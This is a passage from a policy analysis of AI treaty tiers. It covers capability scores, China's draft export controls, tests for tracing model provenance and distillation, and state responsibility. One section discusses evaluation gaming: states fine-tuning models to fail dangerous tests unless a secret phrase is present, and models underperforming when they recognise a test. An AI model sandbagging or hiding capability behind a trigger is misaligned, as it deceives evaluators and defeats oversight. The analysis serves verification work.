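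These gaps are small beside the uncertainty of the index. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 is 11 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the frontier. If two models each have a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference between them is:

√(5.5² + 5.5²) = 7.8 points

A difference of 4.7 points is within that margin, and one of 9.3 is just outside it. The true margin may be smaller, because models that take the same tests share some of the errors. The gap may also be larger than the table suggests. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points for a lag of four months, more than the 4.7 that steady growth would give, perhaps because the frontier advances in jumps.

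Open-weight models also advance in jumps, so many states could cross a threshold on the same day. If the threshold had been 40 on the revised Intelligence Index, no open-weight model would have met it in late October. On 4 November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, and every state with a cluster built for Kimi K3 could then have reached the threshold.

### China's draft export controls

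China has drafted a rule that combines a measure of compute, a measure of size and a ranking. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. One entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

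- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten

According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training or speeding up inference. The compute figure is the one the Biden administration used in its 2023 executive order and California later adopted, and the ministry says it referred to international practice.

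Other AI entries use different indicators. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems for detecting AI-generated media need a licence if their accuracy and recall are at least 98 per cent. For some networking technology, the condition is a cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips. Separately from the three tests above, the draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data".

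Kimi K3 gives different results on the three tests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 1.9×10^25, if Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens | Below |
| 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Above |
| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Probably qualifies on at least one |

To reach the compute threshold with its 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would have needed this many training tokens:

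10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04×10^11) = 1.6×10^14, or 160 trillion

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's data, reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to be above the compute line on 20 October, and that the largest runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP. For now, the parameter threshold covers more Chinese models than the compute line does. Four exceed it, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026). ChinaTalk argues that total parameters suit Chinese models better than FLOP, because developers short of chips tend to build very large models and use only a small part for each token.

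Size is only a rough guide to capability. If GLM-5.4 matches much larger models, as Z.ai says, it is as capable as some models above the size threshold while being less than half the threshold size. Developers can also improve a model through post-training without changing its size. In July DeepSeek released a new version of its V4 Flash model with the same size and structure, having redone only the post-training, according to IT之家. A developer could also avoid the licence by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but this would be smaller than some developers want. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

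A developer could stay under the compute test's threshold by reporting fewer tokens than it trained on or, as State C does, by replacing some of its own training with a foreign model's answers.

The ranking is the only one of the three that measures capability, and it is the vaguest. The draft refers to "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms at home and abroad without naming any. A model can qualify by overall performance, but also by specialised skills, number of calls worldwide, safety or training efficiency. A weak model could therefore qualify because it is cheap and popular. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a top-ten place in one narrow category might be enough.

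Even on a single list, a model's rank depends on whether the list includes every model or only one per company. In late November the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on the Intelligence Index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware. With one entry per company, Kimi would be comfortably in the top ten. If the list included every model and each of those four American companies had three above Kimi, it would be thirteenth at best.

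Akin says the ranking applies at the time of export. A developer could exploit this by keeping a model off the main leaderboards until after the export, so that a licence officer would have no ranking to consult. An unchanged model can also drop out of the top ten when a competitor releases a better one. That may be acceptable in an export rule, which needs a decision on one day, but a tier rule based on rank would reclassify states whenever companies elsewhere released better models.

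The draft is much less strict about how a model reaches foreigners than the three tests suggest. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so anyone who has Kimi K3's weights can keep using them. In its answers to journalists in IT之家, the ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, in most cases granted as soon as the company files. An analyst quoted by Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says it is unclear what this process would mean in practice and expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

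The controls do not cover API access. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but using it to answer foreign users' questions from servers in China does not. State C could therefore collect millions of answers from a restricted Chinese model without anyone needing an export licence, while a company that installed the same model in State A's data centre would need one. The rule controls transfers of technology as the draft defines it, and distillation transfers some of a model's ability without transferring that technology.

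The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a consultation draft, although the firm may have written it before comments closed. Exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and this requirement will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

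Registration has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although its roughly 3 trillion parameters would put it above the proposed threshold. ChinaTalk had pointed out that the draft gave companies a reason to publish large models quickly, since weights made public before the rule becomes final would be exempt.

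In the draft, the ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops and remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A similar provision would be useful in a treaty, because a fixed threshold of 2 trillion parameters will cover more and more models as they grow. But the ministry gives no timetable, and many governments would have to agree to each change in a treaty.

### Faults in the scores

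State C's score may be too high because it can choose what its student model learns. If it trains the student on the teacher's worked solutions to competition mathematics, the student will do well on tests of that subject but perhaps be no better than before at running a long software project. This kind of error could easily change the state's tier. If public tests overstate a student by 5 points on Epoch AI's index, the student appears about four months more advanced than it is.

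There is some evidence that this happens, but it doesn't isolate distillation as the cause. Open-weight models do worse on private questions and long tasks than on public benchmarks. Tom's Hardware reported that when Artificial Analysis revised its index, Chinese models also fell further behind on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model is likely to make things up. Leaked questions or training aimed at well-known benchmarks would produce the same pattern in a model that wasn't distilled from a foreign one.

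A treaty would also give states facing inspections a reason to score badly, whereas companies want high scores because they attract customers. A state could submit an old model, or fine-tune a strong one to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Some models might also underperform without being told to, if they can recognise a test and have learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

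State A can't hide the capability of a public model, because evaluators can test an original copy. State B's base model is also public, which limits what State B can hide. If the fine-tuned version scores far below the original on dangerous tasks, evaluators know that something has changed. Fine-tuning for a narrow job can damage other skills, so a drop isn't proof of deceit, but it is a good reason to look further.

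States C and D can hide more capability, because State C's student may be much better than its public base and State D's model has no public original. Evaluators who have the weights could fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and see whether the missing ability suddenly returns. Evaluators with only API access must trust the state to serve them the model it uses itself. An access rule for inspectors would therefore have to cover the weights.

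Saturated tests are a problem even when everyone is honest. In the formula CAISI uses, a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ. The table shows what happens on a test of 70 equally difficult tasks when a model's ability rises by one unit.

| θ − δ before and after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Gain | Standard error of the first score |
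|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 6.0 points |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

The improvement in ability is the same in both rows. On the hard test, it is almost four times the standard error, but on the easy test, chance alone could hide it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on the public mathematics problems, so a tier rule based on those problems would have treated the two models as equals.

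The treaty body can write harder tests, but then it has to connect the new scores to the old ones. The usual way is to give some models both tests and fit all the results on one scale. If developers have since trained models on the old questions, the old test will seem easier than it was, and that error will carry over into the new scale.

### The case for measuring capability anyway

Despite these faults, capability is more closely related than compute to the harm a treaty is meant to prevent. An attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same damage whether or not the attacker trained the model used. Kimi K3's result on the simulated attack applies to any state that can run the model with similar tools, even one with no domestic training compute.

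Capability tests are also less affected by progress in algorithms, which weakens any fixed training threshold. The result of testing whether a model can take over a particular network means the same thing however little compute the developer used. The test would also detect an improvement like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most input indicators would miss.

Scher and colleagues fall back on compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. This reason is much weaker for State A, which acquires an existing model that somebody can test first. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights, so a treaty body in their position would have had a preliminary score before the first download. For State C, the base model's score is available in advance, and the teacher's score gives a rough idea of what the student might reach,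 though reinforcement learning could take it further. State D's model has no score until training has produced something to test, and until then a treaty body can measure only the chips, the electricity and the planned size of the run.

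## Establishing where a model came from and who answers for it

Test scores can't be used to tell whether a state trained its model from scratch, copied it, or trained it on a foreign model's outputs. A treaty that treats these cases differently needs a technical finding about which earlier models and data went into the model, and a legal finding about whether the state is responsible for the people who made it. Inspectors could prove that a company in State C built its distilled model on Alibaba's Qwen and still have no grounds for holding State C's government responsible.

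### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. Before pre-training, a developer fills the weights with random numbers. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights, and their order is arbitrary. If two developers start separately, unit 7 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 7 in the other model than to resemble that model's unit 3,000. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in unit 7 but leaves the unit in its place.

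The test looks for this shared order:

1. Take the same layer from both models and calculate the cosine similarity of every unit in one with every unit in the other. It is 1 for two rows with the same pattern and about 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the pairs follow the original order.
4. Convert the result to a p-value, which is the probability of so close a match if the models were independent.
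5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d_i is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units and their partners are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Only the last two are swapped, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, with a p-value of about 0.02. If the partners are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, r is −0.3, which is not evidence of a shared origin. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-value for a fine-tuned copy is far smaller.

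The table shows some results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | True relationship | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Independent | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.36 |
| Code Llama | Derived from Llama 2 | Below 10^−307 |
| Llemma | Derived from Llama 2 | Below 10^−307 |

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of this design, which make 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 related pairs. Inspectors can choose its false-positive rate by setting the threshold, and a threshold of 0.01 flags 1 per cent of independent pairs. The test has no similar guarantee about missed cases, and the 69 pairs amount to far fewer than 69 separate trials because they share so many models.

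The false-positive rate holds if one model's starting weights are random in a way that favours no position and its training treats all hidden units alike. Standard training methods meet both conditions. The test needs no assumption about the other model, so inspectors can rely on a low p-value even if they distrust the state that supplied that model. A high p-value proves much less, because someone may have reordered the units to hide the match.

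Training two models on the same data does not produce a false finding of common origin. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, starting from different random weights, and found no sign of common origin after up to 18 billion tokens.

Continued training does little to hide which model another was built from. The test still detected Llemma's origin after it had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. That is 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training, more than the one-third share at which the European guidelines treat a modified model as a new one. State B fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens and State C on 32 billion, so neither would come close to hiding its model's origin.

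### Disguised and partial copies

An evader can easily defeat the basic test by reordering a model's hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In many language models, each layer has two sets of weights, the gate and up projections, whose results the model multiplies together unit by unit. Anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way, or the answers change. The second test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each set of weights, and measures whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree however the evader reordered the units.

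This version also works on models of different designs, but it has no mathematical guarantee against false positives. In practice, its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and its results for related pairs were almost zero. It still detected a derivative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 hidden-unit blocks with a wider one trained from scratch. They replaced only one block at a time, so a state that retrained all of them might hide the origin better.

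The second test can also show which parts two models share. Meta made a 3-billion-parameter Llama by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter one, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept. A treaty body could use the test on a model that combines a domestic language model with a foreign component.

Both tests require a reference model to compare with the suspect model. The weights of Qwen and Kimi K3 are public, but if a state had stolen a closed model, inspectors would need to get the weights from the model's developer. The tests also don't show which model descends from the other. If two ministries separately fine-tuned Qwen, their models would be related even though neither ministry had copied the other.

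The tests also treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because its weights started from a different random initialization. They would show that State C's student was built on Qwen, but not that it was distilled from Claude, even if Anthropic supplied Claude's weights for comparison. If a state trained a model from random weights entirely on Claude's answers, the model would pass as fully independent.

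### Testing descent through an API

A state might refuse to hand over its model's weights and only let inspectors query the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for this situation based on the order of the original developer's training data. Models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones, and traces of the order survive fine-tuning. Inspectors would measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example, then correlate those probabilities with the training order. Since developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no correlation except by chance.

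Tests of this method on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters gave p-values of at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. In principle, inspectors don't even need an API. A few hundred tokens of text from the suspect model can be enough if the original developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. A method that avoids this retraining needs several hundred thousand tokens.

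The test's main weakness is that it depends on cooperation. To test State C's student model, inspectors would need Alibaba's record of the order of Qwen's training data. The API would also have to return token probabilities, or inspectors would have to estimate them from the model's predictions.

Simply comparing two models' answers is much less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of Code Llama, which is derived from Llama 2, were further from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated original Llama.

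### Detecting distillation

Distillation leaves no inherited units to match, so inspectors have to look for traces of the teacher in how the student writes. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found this very difficult from the student alone but much easier with an earlier model from the same family. Their method collects answers from several possible teachers and calculates how much better the student predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier model does:

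score = loss of earlier model − loss of student

Suppose State C's base model has an average loss of 1.40 on Claude's answers and 0.95 on Gemini's, and the student has losses of 1.05 and 0.90. The scores, which are the drops in loss, are 0.35 for Claude and 0.05 for Gemini, so training has moved the student mainly toward Claude. The student's losses alone might suggest that Gemini was the teacher, because the loss on Gemini's answers is still lower.

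To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 small models and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates almost every time. Using the student's loss alone did no better than guessing for one teacher and failed every time for the other two. The full procedure requires a clear lead for the same teacher on two separate sets of questions before a model is declared distilled.

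State C would be a fairly easy case because its base model is public and can serve as the earlier model. The large Chinese developers would be harder. In the experiments, each student learned from one teacher in the last stage of training, but US agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The candidate teachers may also have learned from one another. When Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match, but R1 may contain traces of an American model. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a stake in such findings.

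Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some comparison models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measure which group a suspect model resembles. In a preliminary experiment with one small teacher, the test detected every distilled model at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. That rate would still be a problem for a treaty body. If it tested 100 models, 10 of them distilled, it would expect to find all 10 and wrongly accuse about two of the other 90.

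Identifying the individual questions used to train a student model is harder still. On one public dataset, the method in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) has an 86 per cent chance of ranking a question from the distillation set above one from outside it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The ranking could help an investigator decide where to look, but it is weak evidence about any single question.

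A correct match may still have an innocent explanation. People have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web, so a developer that trains on web pages will also train on those answers without sending ChatGPT a question. Its model may pick up the same phrases and even call itself ChatGPT. Researchers also publish datasets of model answers for others to train on. In either case, a detection test could correctly show that the student learned from the teacher's text but still suggest the wrong explanation for how the developer got it.

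### Account records

The company that runs the teacher model has separate evidence in its own logs. The US advisory tells providers to look for accounts with similar registration and payment details, new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and usage that is high for the subscription price. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can look much the same. Resellers, which the advisory calls "transfer stations", also pass on requests without revealing who sent them.

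Logs record what a customer asked and received, but not whether it trained a model on the answers. Testing the student model may detect the teacher's style but can't identify the account that requested the answers. Together they make a much stronger case, especially if the student improved soon after the requests and in the same skills. The strongest evidence would be the teacher's answers in the student's training data, which only the student's developer or an inspector with access to its files could find.

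### South Korea's sovereign-model contest

South Korea has already had to decide what counts as a domestic model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public support in building independent foundation models rather than fine-tuned foreign ones. When it judged the first round in January 2026, the ministry accepted open-source designs, but to count as independent, a model had at minimum to be trained from newly initialized weights.

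By then, three of the five teams faced accusations. The head of the start-up Sionic AI claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was the high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which adjust the scale of the signals passing through each layer. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate checkpoints at a public session. It also argued that normalisation weights look similar in many unrelated models. The accuser then apologised.

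Simple arithmetic supports Upstage's argument. Normalisation weights are usually positive numbers that don't vary much. If two independent sets both have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is about:

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

Two unrelated sets of numbers, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, have a raw similarity of about 0.99. Shuffling one set would leave that figure almost unchanged, which would show that it isn't evidence of copying. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure shared order instead of relying on raw similarity.

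Training logs can supply the positive evidence that Upstage needed. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss starts near log(100,000), or 11.5. The loss starts far lower if the model starts from trained weights. A developer could invent a loss curve, but inspectors could load an early checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

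Naver Cloud, by contrast, admitted that its model used a vision encoder with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into a form the language model can process. Naver said that it had chosen the encoder for compatibility and had developed the core language model itself. The complaint against SK Telecom was weaker because it concerned similarities to DeepSeek's design and to the code for running DeepSeek's models, which are not evidence of shared weights.

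The ministry advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It excluded Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement, although its overall score was high enough, and dropped NC AI because of its score. The outcome therefore depended partly on how much foreign material a domestic model may contain, which a test can't settle. A treaty would have to specify whether one borrowed component makes the whole model foreign.

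The Korean condition would exclude the models of States A, B and C and accept State D's. But it does not reliably identify distillation, because a developer can start from fresh weights and still train on the outputs of another company's model.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Even a full record of a model's origin does not settle whether a government is responsible for it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. The table applies the main rules for deciding when conduct counts as a state's own.

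| Who acts | When the conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry, the army or another state organ | Whenever it acts in that capacity | The health ministry fine-tunes a model |
| A body with governmental powers under national law | When it uses those powers | A company licenses AI systems on the government's behalf |
| A private or state-owned company | When the state instructs, directs or controls that conduct | A ministry orders a company to distil Claude |
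| Anyone | When the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | The government takes over a distillation project and defends it as state policy |

Courts require strong proof of control before they treat a private group's conduct as a state's own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that their abuses did not count as American conduct without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations concerned. The court confirmed this approach in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted a looser test of overall control, but applied it to organised armed groups. Funding or even owning a company is therefore not enough by itself to make a state responsible for what the company does.

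A government's knowledge can still matter, because a state may have its own duty to prevent harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that it must have known were in its waters, without having to find that Albania had laid them. But this kind of responsibility requires a duty to act, which is hard to find for distillation. Distillation is not illegal, as The Straits Times points out, and a company that breaks Anthropic's terms breaks a private contract.

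A treaty can set a stricter rule for its members. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under a similar AI rule, inspectors would need to show only that a developer was under the state's jurisdiction, not that the government controlled it. This might suit obligation tiers well, since a state can move to a higher tier without having done anything wrong.

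### The American accusation and China's reply

Advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September 2026, shows how far a finding about where a model came from can diverge from a finding about who answers for it. In it, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. SecureWorld calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the distillation so far.

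| Company | What the advisory alleges, in SecureWorld's summary |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models for R1 and V3, and prompted models to write out their hidden reasoning |
| Moonshot | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and agent work |
| MiniMax | Used Claude and Gemini models for M2, and tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
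| StepFun | Used Claude and GPT-5 models for the coding and agent skills of Step 4 |
| Z.ai | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for reasoning |

Parts of the account can be checked against release dates, and some of it needs explaining. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. SecureWorld lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among DeepSeek's targets, but all three came out later, so they could have contributed only to updated versions. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3's weights in July, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. That would fit thezvi's view that distillation helped mainly with post-training.

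The advisory says only this about the Chinese state's role: the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). SecureWorld notes that this is an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop summarises the agencies' position as being that the Chinese government tacitly encouraged the companies but did not direct them. On that evidence, the companies' distillation would not count as China's conduct under the general rules.

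Reuters' review of Chinese documents, published by The Straits Times, also suggests that the state doesn't closely control distillation. In January eight government agencies issued a policy for AI in manufacturing that supports fine-tuning and distillation, but the documents Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distil American models. Some developers have asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. If that account is accurate, at least some companies are unsure what the government permits.

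The much smaller military project described earlier has a clearer link to the state. A unit of the People's Liberation Army is a state organ, so when its researchers trained a model on GPT-3.5's summaries, that was China's own conduct, whether or not it broke any international obligation. A treaty body that looked only at the largest campaigns would miss the case that is easiest to attribute.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 9 September that the accusation had no factual or legal basis, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. It says American companies' own reports show that they extensively distil Chinese models, and it objects to the regional restrictions in the American companies' terms of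 use. None of these points is a direct denial that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers. The Foreign Ministry came closer to a denial when it credited China's progress to technological self-reliance.

Chinese officials had reportedly been more open in private. At the July talks in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model answers might in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to one US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

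The Business Times' *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports that the six companies did not respond to Bloomberg either. Outsiders can't settle the dispute between Washington and the developers, who call distillation only one factor in their progress. The public evidence is mostly statements by the US government and companies that sell the teacher models. To settle the dispute, a neutral body would need those companies' request logs and the Chinese companies' training data.

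### What inspectors could establish

An inspectorate's findings would depend mostly on its access. The table assumes the tests work on frontier models as they do on the smaller ones researchers have tried.

| Fact | With weights and training logs | With weights only | With an API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descends from a known open-weight model | Yes | Yes, unless the disguise is very thorough | Perhaps, with the original developer's training order |
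| Started from random weights | Yes, if the checkpoints and logs agree | No, only that it matches no known model | No |
| Learned from a particular teacher | Yes, if the logs identify the source of the data | Probably, with one teacher and an earlier model to compare | Perhaps, if the API gives token probabilities |
| Bought the answers or found them in public data | Often, with the teacher company's records | No | No |
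| Acted on the government's instructions | No | No | No |

State A's model is an exact copy of a public download, so inspectors who have the file could identify it by its digital fingerprint. Of the others, State B's model would be the easiest to trace, because its base is public and its fine-tuning is light. Inspectors could also identify State C's base from the weights, but they would need State C's training data to be confident about which teacher model it used. State D would have to keep its early checkpoints, because without them it could show only that its model matches no known one.

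A state could delete its logs before inspectors arrive, which might leave them with only the weights. A treaty could require developers to record digital fingerprints of their checkpoints and datasets with the inspectorate during training. The fingerprints would not reveal the contents, but inspectors could later use them to confirm that the files they received were the ones the developer had used. A developer could still leave a dataset out of the record.

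Even full access to the model would not let inspectors answer the last question in the table. To show that a government directed a company's work, they would need contracts, budgets, official orders or testimony from people who worked there. States are unlikely to let a treaty body search for such evidence, which is a good reason to define a state's responsibility by jurisdiction.

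## Tier rules that could handle acquired capability

A treaty that makes states responsible for every developer under their jurisdiction still has to specify what those developers must do and which states have heavier duties. At least four rules could cover models that a state acquires from abroad. No published treaty draft seems to contain any of them in full, so the clauses below, including their thresholds and deadlines, are illustrative, though several parts come from existing law or proposals.

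To compare the rules, suppose that States A, B and C each serve their model from 64 H100s and that State D owns 6,500 H100s. State A's model is Kimi K3. States B and D have done the same training as before, and State C has done only its basic run of 6×10^21 FLOP.

### Rule 1: Domestic training, with duties on the releasing state

> (1) A state is in the upper tier if a developer under its jurisdiction has trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP in the past three years. (2) Before such a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to the model, the state shall test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs that it could escape control. The state shall send the results to the treaty body 60 days before the developer publishes any weights. (3) The state shall make companies that sell API access detect and stop unauthorised bulk collection of answers for training,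 including through linked accounts.

This rule puts State D in the upper tier and the other three states in the lower one. China would have to test Kimi K3 before State A could download it, and the United States would have to make its companies look for State C's requests. These duties replace any attempt to count inherited compute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach to publishing weights, but it concerns models, and linking release duties to tiers for states goes further.

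The releasing state and its developers bear nearly all the burden. The evidence is a test report, training records and the API companies' customer data. Testing can be quick. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July. That was enough time for a few cyber benchmarks, but probably not for careful biological tests or for software companies to fix the flaws a new model can find.

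A longer notice period leaves every state that relies on open weights further behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it, and a 60-day notice delay would have made that 124 days.

Many American companies would object to anything that slows open releases. In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting were options, according to Lawfare. Two open letters followed, the first on 22 July from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The Atlantic Council reports that this letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, and that it compared a ban to a tax on American start-ups.

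The second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. It argues that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices or becoming locked into one supplier. It also argues that open weights help security, because defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and outsiders can examine an open model for faults. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

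Open weights help both defenders and attackers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate, because hosted models had blocked the work. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the second letter in a statement published by Anthropic (2026). He opposes a ban on open weights and calls harmless open-weight models a public good, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to roll out. He proposes that governments test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed,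 and use the results to judge whether openness adds to the danger.

His distinction between fields is useful for the clause. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, so 60 days' notice helps defenders. Sixty days would do little against a new virus, so a model that fails the biological test should stay unpublished until the developer has fixed the problem. This is stricter than the letter's signatories might like, but they support rigorous evaluation and object mainly to "premature restrictions".

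Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight* says that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI later signed the letter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who fear that safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

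Testing closed models as well would partly meet that criticism and give early warning. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has pointed out that closed models are good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do. If open weights lag by four to eight months, the treaty body has about that long to prepare after a closed model shows a dangerous result.

By contrast, the White House told leading companies on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. He was exaggerating, but tests do go out of date quickly, so a treaty should set out the duty to test in its text and let the treaty body revise the tests.

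The clause on bulk collection is harder to enforce than it looks because collection can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 1.3 million tokens per account, worth about $20 at Moonshot's prices. A per-account limit low enough to catch this would also catch ordinary customers, which is why the clause mentions linked accounts.

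A limit on extracting weights can easily miss distillation. The AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), required certain data centres to restrict any connection through which someone could extract a model's weights within six months. At roughly four bytes a token, State C's 32 billion tokens take up 128 GB, less than a tenth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. A connection too slow to carry those weights in six months could still deliver all of State C's answers in about 16 days.

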